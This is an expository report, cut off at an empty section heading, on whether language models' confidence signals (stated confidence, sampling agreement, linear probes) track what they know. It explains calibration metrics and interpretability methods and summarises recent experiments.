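# Do Language Models' Internal Uncertainty Signals Track What They Know?

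## What calibration measures, and how a model's internal confidence is tested

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. One sign of its confidence in an answer is the probability it assigned to the answer's words (the output probability). Another is a phrase such as "I am 70% sure" that it writes when a user asks how sure it is (the stated confidence). Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

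A model that attaches "70% sure" to every answer and gets 70% of its answers right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue as to which answers are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses this case to show how little the definition of calibration requires. The model doesn't have to distinguish stored facts from guesses internally, since a fixed phrase would produce the same result. Another model with the same accuracy might use its internal state to work out how well supported each answer is. An average over many questions may not distinguish the two models, so researchers have to examine the internal states of real language models to find out which one they resemble.

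Behavioural calibration is agreement between a model's expressed confidence and its accuracy, averaged over a set of questions. A model has mechanistic calibration if a signal inside it varies with what it knows and it uses that signal to produce its reports or decisions. The model that always writes "70%" has only behavioural calibration. A model whose internal state perfectly separates known from unknown answers, but which writes "99%" after all of them, has neither, because its expressed confidence is wrong on average and it doesn't use the signal.

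"Mechanistic calibration" is not an established term. The closest concept appears in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026), where the experimenters shift a model's internal state in a chosen direction by increasing amounts and count an answer as uncertain if a small shift changes it. This measures how easily the answer changes, which may or may not track what the model knows.

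"Behavioural calibration" also has another meaning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) applies the phrase to a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t* written in the prompt. Under the paper's scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points at *t* = 0.9. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct towards this goal. Putting *t* in the training prompts failed because the model's refusal rate hardly changed with it. Training the model to write down a confidence, and then withholding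 every answer whose confidence was below the threshold, worked better. Both papers use the term to describe when a model abstains, but the discussion below uses it in the averaged sense.

A model can also be well calibrated on average without assessing its own knowledge. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by reducing a loss, which is higher when the model gives lower probability to the text that actually follows. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that assigns too much total probability to the texts it rates as likely. Scaling all those probabilities down by the same factor, and the rest up to compensate, would reduce the loss, so training should already have made this correction in a well-trained model. The argument covers only one cut-off between likely and less likely texts, so it establishes less than full calibration. But the correction requires no knowledge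 of which particular answers are right, because it scales the probabilities of all the likely texts together.

Later training often worsens calibration. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Developers have since largely stopped reporting calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

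### Scores for calibration and for sorting

The usual score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, with *n* answers in *M* bins,

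$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If a model's confidence always equals its overall accuracy (its base rate), every answer falls in one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is zero. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prove the same for a root-mean-square version of the score. They add that calibration depends on both the model and the question set. A confidence that fits the whole set can be far off on one topic, and on the subset of questions the model gets wrong, any confidence above zero is an error. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which papers seldom justify.

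The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the numerical values and looks only at order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-}).$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the confidence of a right answer and $s^{-}$ that of a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. If a model's confidence fell for every answer but the ranking of the answers didn't change, the AUROC would stay the same.

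The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts, and the algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full, is short. Take all the answers with confidence $p_k$. Let $w_k$ be their share of the total and $q_k$ the fraction of them that are right. Their average squared error is

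$$q_k(p_k-1)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Averaged over the groups, the last term equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the spread of the $q_k$ around the base rate $\bar y$. Hence

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The reliability term is $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$, the weighted squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The resolution term is $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2$, the weighted spread of accuracy around the overall average. The remaining term, uncertainty, is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$.

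Despite its name, the reliability term measures error. It is the squared counterpart of ECE, and zero is best. Resolution measures how far the confidence levels divide the questions into groups with different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the question set and the model's accuracy on it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that uncertainty equals the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, so a forecast beats that benchmark only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

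To illustrate the scores, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right, and three forecasters each assign a confidence to every answer. Forecaster A gives 0.5 every time. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 500 answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.1 to the other 500, of which 10% are right. Forecaster C splits the answers into the same two groups but gives 0.99 to the first and 0.6 to the second.

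| Forecaster | Confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.295 | 0.129 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.90 |

A and B have the same ECE, and C's is much worse. Yet C is more useful than A for choosing which answers to check, because checking the lower half under C catches 450 of the 500 errors, while A doesn't divide the answers into halves. Some confidence signals measured in real models also have nearly equal ECE but differ greatly in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Under B, a random right answer falls in the high group 90% of the time and a random wrong one falls in the low group 90% of the time, so the right answer has higher confidence in 81% of pairs. Another 18% of pairs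 are ties, which count half, so B's AUROC is 0.90.

A's forecast, the constant base rate, is the only one that is perfectly reliable and yet discriminates nothing, according to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021). *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution ignores direction. If a forecaster reversed B, giving 0.1 to the mostly right half and 0.9 to the mostly wrong half, resolution would stay at 0.16, but the AUROC would drop to 0.10 and the reliability term would worsen, rising to 0.64. Resolution's insensitivity to direction does little harm when testing a signal inside a network, because an experimenter can flip the sign.

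C sorts its answers well but its numbers are wrong, which is easy to fix. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks. A network turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by one number *T*, fitted on questions with known answers. A *T* above 1 moves the probabilities closer to an even split between the options. On a 110-layer image classifier, this cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predictions. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the top answer.

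For a single right-or-wrong confidence *p* the logit is $z = \ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, which is 4.60 for C's 0.99 and 0.41 for its 0.6. Dividing by a positive *T* cannot change the sign of *z*, so no temperature can bring 0.6 below 0.5, although the right value there is 0.1. The temperature that does most for C's ECE, about 2.1, turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.6 into 0.55, and the ECE falls only from 0.295 to about 0.22. A full repair needs a shift as well as a stretch. Platt scaling, an older method of which temperature scaling is a special case, fits both and outputs

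$$\sigma(az+b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

With *a* ≈ 1.05 and *b* ≈ −2.62, C's 0.99 becomes 0.9 and its 0.6 becomes 0.1, which is forecaster B.

Neither method can do anything for A. Every one of A's logits is zero, so any stretch and shift sends all 1,000 answers to the same new number, and the best such number is the 0.5 that A started with. Rescaling changes the values attached to groups of answers and cannot create groups that the forecaster never formed. (In a multiple-choice test with three or more options, a change of temperature can slightly reorder the confidence of different questions, but it still adds no information.)

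Language models do have faults like C's. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports on a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose yes-or-no verdicts were right only 52.5% of the time. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" by one fitted number raised accuracy to 70.9%, because the margin between the model's scores for the two words already ordered the cases fairly well. A model may therefore have a good signal despite a poor behavioural score, just as A has a perfect ECE without any signal.

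### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and three parts of the design are enough to follow the experiments. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token position a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the outputs of both parts to the vector already there and replaces nothing. At layer ℓ the vector is

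$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention output has joined it. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as the shared channel through which the parts of the network communicate, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. If a model estimates at one layer how well it knows an answer, and uses that estimate when it writes "90%" some tokens later, the estimate has to pass through this channel. Researchers can read the vectors there (the activations), copy them from one run to another, add to them or delete part of them. This requires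 access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has the form

$$\hat y = g(Wh_\ell + b),$$

where *W* and *b* are the numbers to fit and *g* turns the result into a prediction, for example a probability. To look for a confidence signal, a researcher runs the model on thousands of questions, records an activation for each, notes whether the model's answer was right, and fits the probe to predict that outcome. If the probe then succeeds on fresh questions, the activation contains information that goes with being right.

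The controls determine what else a probe's success shows. A flexible probe trained on enough numbers can pick up accidents of the data. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. Barez and colleagues recommend that check, along with using the simplest probe that works and repeating runs with different data splits. Random labels don't rule out confounds, however. If questions about chemistry are harder than questions about capitals, a probe that detects the subject will predict errors quite well without measuring anything one would call confidence. A probe's failure is also weak evidence, since the information may be present in a form too complex for the probe to detect.

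A deeper limit is that the rest of the network may never use the information a probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively, while a linear probe predicted from its activations whether each statement was true. Tiwari and colleagues broke the activations into 16,384 candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False margin was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

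They then removed groups of features and counted how often the verdict flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of verdicts, depending on the number removed. Removing features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Selection explains some of this difference, since the shared features had to score well on sensitivity to be chosen. More tellingly, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but flipped far fewer verdicts. This was one probe at one layer of one model, but it shows that a probe's reading can change substantially with little change in behaviour.

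A probe that merely correlates with errors is good enough for flagging doubtful answers. Mechanistic calibration also requires that the model itself use the signal. An experimenter can establish this only by changing something inside the network and observing what happens.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting the activation at one place, such as the MLP output of layer 10, with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that place carries information about the landmark. Repeating the swap across layers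 and positions maps where the information travels. To study confidence, the experimenter could pair a question that the model answers with high stated confidence with a similar one that it answers with low stated confidence.

What a patching experiment tests depends on the direction of copying. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour of interest into a run that does not tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If the behaviour depends on two components together, restoring one does not bring it back, but breaking either one removes it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back and breaking one has no effect. A patching result also covers only the difference between the two prompts. The Louvre and Colosseum runs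 cannot reveal the components that recognise a question about a place, because those components do the same thing in both runs.

The choice of metric also affects the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because components add to logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by about 40 percentage points if it starts near 50%, but by only about 1 if it starts at 99%. The same intervention can therefore appear to have very different effects in two experiments that measure confidence as a probability.

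Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

The vector *v* may be the weights of a trained probe, but more often it is a difference of averages, such as the mean activation over questions the model answered correctly minus the mean over those it got wrong. The number α sets the strength and sign of the intervention. If stated confidence rises steadily with α and falls when α is negative, the direction causally influences what the model reports.

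Such a result is easy to overinterpret. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may change several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, and that a direction found on one task may fail on another. Strong enough steering will change almost any output, so a convincing experiment compares the direction with random ones of equal length and checks that the text stays coherent. Even then, steering shows only that a direction can change reported confidence, not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

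Ablation removes something and looks for what breaks. The experimenter can overwrite a component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. It is also possible to delete a single direction *w*, such as one that a probe has found, and leave the rest of the activation in place:

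$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

If deleting the direction stops stated confidence from tracking accuracy but leaves the answers unchanged, the direction mattered specifically for confidence. If the answers get worse too, the deletion may just have damaged the network.

An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) do little until another head is removed, then take over much of its function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backup heads recovered about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of the removed component's importance. The evidence for a confidence mechanism is strongest when several methods agree: a probe finds the signal, patching carries it from one run to another, steering raises and lowers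 the model's reported confidence, and ablation breaks the link between that confidence and accuracy.

### What "knows" means

Testing whether a signal tracks what a model knows requires a measure of knowledge that does not rely on that signal. The experiments use two. Under the sampling definition, a model knows an answer if it gives the right answer across repeated samples. Language models usually draw each token at random from their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. One right answer may be luck, but sixteen out of sixteen is very unlikely to be. The fraction of right answers therefore serves as a graded measure. Under the ranking definition, a model knows an answer if some internal score places the right answer above the wrong ones. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret the gap between the right and wrong logits as the extent to which the model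 knows the answer.

The sampling definition requires an answer key. Without one, researchers can measure only how often the samples agree with each other, and a model that makes the same mistake in every sample has perfect agreement. Agreement can still help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Matta and colleagues drew 16 responses per question from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and measured confidence as the share of responses that meant the same thing. This measure achieved an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596 for two methods that asked the model to assess its own answer. Treating agreement as the model's degree of belief also requires assuming that the spread of sampled answers matches the model's uncertainty about the world, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge.

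The ranking definition has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on which wrong answers are included. Ranking Canberra above Paris as the capital of Australia is much easier than ranking it above Sydney. The two definitions can also disagree about the same question, since a model may rank the right answer first internally but seldom write it, which researchers call hidden knowledge. A probe trained on one definition may therefore score poorly when judged by the other.

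With these tools, we can ask the same four questions about every case. The questions are this report's own way of organizing the evidence. They overlap with the standards that Barez and colleagues set for probing studies, which include control baselines and causal tests but don't cover what happens when a model learns something.

1. Does the signal separate right answers from wrong ones, item by item? AUROC and resolution bear on this. ECE alone cannot settle it, as forecaster A shows.
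2. Does the signal carry more than the question's difficulty? Obscure questions defeat most models, so a probe that has learned to recognise obscurity will predict errors without reading anything particular to the model in front of it.
3. Does changing the signal change the model's reports or decisions? Patching, steering and ablation can answer this, provided that a random change of the same size does not have the same effect.
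4. Does the signal change when the knowledge changes? If researchers teach a model a new fact, a signal of knowledge should rise for questions about that fact, while a signal of difficulty should stay where it was.

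## Three confidence signals with nearly the same calibration error

The choice of score can determine which of a model's confidence signals looks best. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three signals in five open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Four are chat models, and the fifth is a 7-billion-parameter base model, which has only been pretrained. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets. Three sets test factual recall: the most and least popular fifths of PopQA, and SimpleQA, which has short questions designed to be hard for models. The other three contain problems that take several steps to solve: GSM8K, which covers school arithmetic, and the easier and harder levels of the MATH problem set.

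For the stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and a fixed table converted the label into a number. For sampling agreement, Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and measured how much they agreed in meaning. The third signal came from a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained the probe to predict whether the ten sampled answers would disagree more than the median for that model and question set, rather than whether an answer would be correct.

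Ghosh and colleagues pre-registered five hypotheses and the results that would count for or against each. They also set checks that the data had to pass. A person regraded 200 answers and agreed with the automatic grader on 195. The other five were correct mathematics answers that the grader had marked wrong because of their formatting. A probe counted as valid only if it reached an AUROC of 0.65 at some layer and outperformed two baselines, probes trained on shuffled labels and a classifier given only the words of the question. A probe placed before the first layer had to score close to 0.5, because the last token of the prompt carries no information about the question until attention moves it there. One combination of model and question set failed that test, and they dropped its probe. An early version of their code also recorded activations from the answer as the model wrote it, which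 would have leaked information about the outcome to the probe. They fixed this and added a test for it.

### Equal calibration, unequal resolution

Over all test questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sampling agreement. The gap between best and worst was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so the differences among the three are not statistically significant. These results do not support the hypothesis that sampling agreement would have the lowest error, followed by the probe and then stated confidence.

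These pooled figures cover different questions for each signal because some signals were missing or invalid for some models. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
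| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement has the worst ECE here, about twice that of stated confidence, but it also has twice the resolution and the best Brier score. Forecasting 28% every time would give a Brier score of 0.202, which is also the highest resolution any signal could reach on these questions. Stated confidence reaches 16% of that maximum, the probe 25% and sampling agreement 31%. The probe's ECE rises from 0.034 to 0.050 when the number of bins increases from 10 to 15, a bigger change than the whole spread in the pooled comparison. A practical drawback of sampling agreement is that it takes about ten times as much computing.

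Stated confidence has a low ECE because it stays near the base rate. In 9 of the 10 combinations it never rose above 0.5, which makes it similar to forecaster A. But when Ghosh and colleagues asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 13,121 of the 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. The scores in the table are lower because Ghosh and colleagues rescaled stated confidence, fitting the rescaling separately for each model and question set. When a signal carries little information, the best-fitting rescaled value is close to the average accuracy for every question, so the low ECE is partly a result of the rescaling.

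The rescaling probably inflates the resolution as well. It raised the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe's reading across the test questions from 0.086 to 0.83, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations. A forecaster who knew only each model's average accuracy on each question set would have some resolution on the pooled questions without being able to sort the questions within any set. Some of the 0.032 must come from these differences in average accuracy. The other two scores include the same contribution, so sampling agreement's true advantage within a set may be more than twofold.

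The ceiling at 0.5 also created a spurious pattern. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that disagreements between stated confidence and the other signals would fall into distinct types, tied to features of the question. With a cut-off of 0.5, they counted 90 questions with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, and 9 with the reverse. But stated confidence rarely exceeded 0.5, so it could rarely count as high, and all 99 cases came from three combinations. Without the cut-off, the average difference between the two signals was −0.006, and neither question length nor the presence of digits, years or several names predicted the difference.

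A second experiment shows that stated confidence can have a low ECE and little resolution without any rescaling. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on 10,705 questions, of which it got about 81% right. The model's stated confidence took only eight different values and clustered near that accuracy. Its ECE was 0.07, its resolution 0.012 and its AUROC 0.57. A linear probe, trained to predict correctness from the last layer after the model had answered, had an ECE of 0.22, a resolution of 0.064 and an AUROC of 0.88. Choosing by ECE would therefore favour stated confidence, although the probe was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling cut the probe's ECE to 0.006. Much of the original error came from the training set-up, which gave correct answers less weight and used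 stricter grading than the test. More than 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage the model has just read, so the experiment provides little evidence about stored knowledge. On the 164 questions without a passage, the probe's AUROC was only 0.62.

### Three wordings of the confidence question

Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats for stating confidence: the number from 0 to 100, the five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passes, and −0.07 between numbers and passes. They had predicted at least 0.60 for every pair. The wording of the request should matter less than this if stated confidence is a reading of some stable quantity inside the model.

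Under that scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, so a model that is at least 90% sure should never pass. The models passed on 27% of the questions where they had given a number of 90 or more. The numbers were crowded above 90, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything, but this can't explain the weak match between labels and passes. The 7-billion-parameter base model's responses were even more concentrated. It used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea", so Ghosh and colleagues could not test their hypothesis about how base and chat models differ.

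Other results on how much the format matters are mixed. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on PopQA, the average scores of stated confidence stayed much the same across several response scales. This is compatible with weak correlations, since individual questions can swap confidence levels without changing an average. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer and its correctness label fixed in five open models and varied the method of measuring confidence. Changing the method changed both the scores and how stated confidence compared with output probability.

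The timing of a confidence signal also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than Qwen2.5, on mathematics problems. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 when given before solving the problem and 0.791 when given afterwards. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, the probe reads the model before it answers, while sampling agreement uses ten finished answers, so some of the probe's lower resolution may be due to its earlier position.

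### What a probe reads in the first layers

Ghosh and colleagues' last hypothesis was that probes would succeed at an earlier layer for recall than for reasoning, and at an earlier layer in larger models. They first tried five depths and found a gap of 14 percentage points between the two kinds of question. This narrowly passed their pre-registered test, but a stricter test gave a *p*-value of 0.052, and the gap shrank to 6 points when they left out two of the GSM8K results.

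They then repeated the analysis at 21 depths, counting a signal as readable from the first of two consecutive depths where the probe reached an AUROC of 0.65. On average, signals became readable about 7% of the way through the network for recall and about 28% for reasoning. The statistical support was much stronger than in the first analysis (*p* = 0.004), but they designed this version after seeing the first results, so it deserves less trust than a test fixed in advance. GSM8K accounts for much of the difference. Its signals appeared between 30% and 60% of depth, while three of the four valid probes on the harder MATH problems already met the criterion at 5%. Without GSM8K, the gap falls from 21 points to 13. Signals did not reliably appear earlier in larger models.

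The probe's early success is weak evidence that a model registers almost at once whether it can recall a fact, because the classifier that saw only the question's words often did as well or better. This bag-of-words classifier represents a question by which words occur in it, ignoring their order and giving rare words more weight. Ghosh and colleagues trained it, like the probe, to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree. At the depth where the probe first succeeded, the bag-of-words classifier scored higher in 12 of the 24 valid combinations and tied in one more. For recall, it scored higher in 9 of 11. With the 7-billion-parameter chat model on the least popular PopQA questions, the probe at layer 1 had an AUROC of 0.70 and the bag-of-words classifier had 0.79.

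So the early recall results are not evidence that the network has computed anything about its own knowledge by that point. A single layer of attention can bring a blend of the question's word vectors to the last position, and a linear probe on that blend is much like a bag-of-words classifier. The words may indicate what kind of fact the question asks for, or that a name in it is rare, and a model's answers will vary more on some kinds of question than on others. A predictor can do well using question difficulty alone. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a predictor that was given each question's difficulty and ignored the answer had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83.

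The probe did better than the word counts at deeper layers. On GSM8K, it beat them in all four valid combinations at the first depth where it succeeded, for example by 0.71 to 0.50 in the base model. On recall, the best layer beat them in every valid combination, by 0.93 to 0.79 for the base model on popular PopQA questions. These margins somewhat overstate the probe's advantage, because it was tested at 21 depths and a combination counted as valid only if some layer beat the word counts. Still, the middle and later layers seem to carry information about the coming disagreement that word counts miss. One model's probe can't show whether that information concerns the model's own knowledge or only the question's difficulty.

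### What weak sorting costs

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated signal follows its diagonal. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares two signals from one model that have nearly the same diagram but differ greatly in how well they detect errors. The model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, takes images as well as text, and it had to name the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. Both its stated confidence and its output probability lay between 0.8 and 1, close to the diagonal. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for output probability.

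However, the model made only one mistake on the 100 photographs, so the 0.92 means only that this wrong answer had a lower output probability than about 91 of the 99 right ones. The results on degraded photographs are better evidence. The AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.91 with strong glare, where the model made 13 mistakes, and 0.57 and 0.96 with heavy motion blur, where it made 7. In very dark photographs, however, accuracy fell to 22% while both signals stayed high, and neither was much use for finding the errors.

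In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) used simulated data to estimate how much an AUROC well below 1 matters in practice. They generated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong, and drew confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, a higher one for right answers and a lower one for wrong answers. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any remaining problem came from the overlap. The AUROC was 0.71. To reduce wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold every answer below a certain confidence, including 52% of its right answers. About one in eight of the answers it still gave was wrong.

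At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would be about 28% of right answers, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above. Yona and colleagues put most published results on realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. They suspect that models lack the information to do much better, but acknowledge the opposing view that models have it and researchers need better ways to extract it.

How many right answers a system must withhold to limit errors depends on the shape of the overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers, which AUROC does not capture. Alves and Vermeersch measured how many answers a system could release without human review while keeping 95% of the released answers correct. The system could release 62% using their probe and none using stated confidence. Output probability and three classifiers trained on the text alone all had an AUROC of 0.80, yet the share of answers the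 system could release using them ranged from 9% to 23%. Meeting a demanding target depends on whether any wrong answers get the very highest scores, whereas AUROC averages over the whole range. For this reason, Yona and colleagues advise against relying on either ECE or AUROC and recommend plotting the full curve of right answers kept against errors allowed.

### Whether calibration error deserves its place

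ECE can get worse when a signal improves. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives a small example. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and an event never happens in the first kind and always happens in the second. A forecaster who gives 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. Changing the forecasts to 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second separates the two kinds perfectly but raises the ECE to 0.499. A milder mismatch may occur in real models. Matta and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a version trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On 200 questions, the calibration error of sampling agreement fell from 0.365 to 0.325, while its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, about chance.

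Calibration is still worth measuring because people act on the numbers. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Someone who minds getting wet nine times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing should take one whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, following this rule is the best use of it, even when a better forecaster could have given sharper numbers. They prove that taking calibrated forecasts at face value is the best use of them for every decision of this kind, and that only calibrated forecasts have this property. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a person who takes slightly miscalibrated forecasts at face value loses on average at most twice the ECE compared with the best possible use of the same forecasts, so an ECE of 0.04 limits the average loss to 0.08.

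A good AUROC doesn't protect users in this way, so someone who took forecaster C's 0.99 at face value would run too much risk. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) similarly argues that a related ranking-based score is unsuitable for judging numbers that people will read as probabilities, because the score barely changed when recalibration greatly improved the confidences.

The guarantee only compares different uses of the same forecast, and even forecaster A meets it in full. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that ECE is only a loose bound on the loss. The guarantee also assumes that the user has no relevant information that the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient may do worse by following a calibrated probability computed from the records alone.

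ECE still matters less than resolution and AUROC for judging what a model knows, because rescaling can correct it. But the correction holds only while the questions stay similar. Ferdous fitted a temperature to the stated confidence on clean photographs, which cut the ECE there from 0.090 to 0.002. Applied to the darkest photographs, the same correction raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Alves and Vermeersch had a milder version of this problem: at a cut-off of 0.5, the answers their probe accepted were 95% correct on familiar kinds of question and 88% correct on six new datasets.

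## Components that change confidence without changing the answer

Temperature scaling changes a model's confidence by dividing its logits by one fitted number. Some neurons in the last layer of a language model have much the same effect within the model itself. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons do this in seven older open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They studied next-token predictions in ordinary text, not answers to questions.

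### Entropy neurons and token frequency neurons

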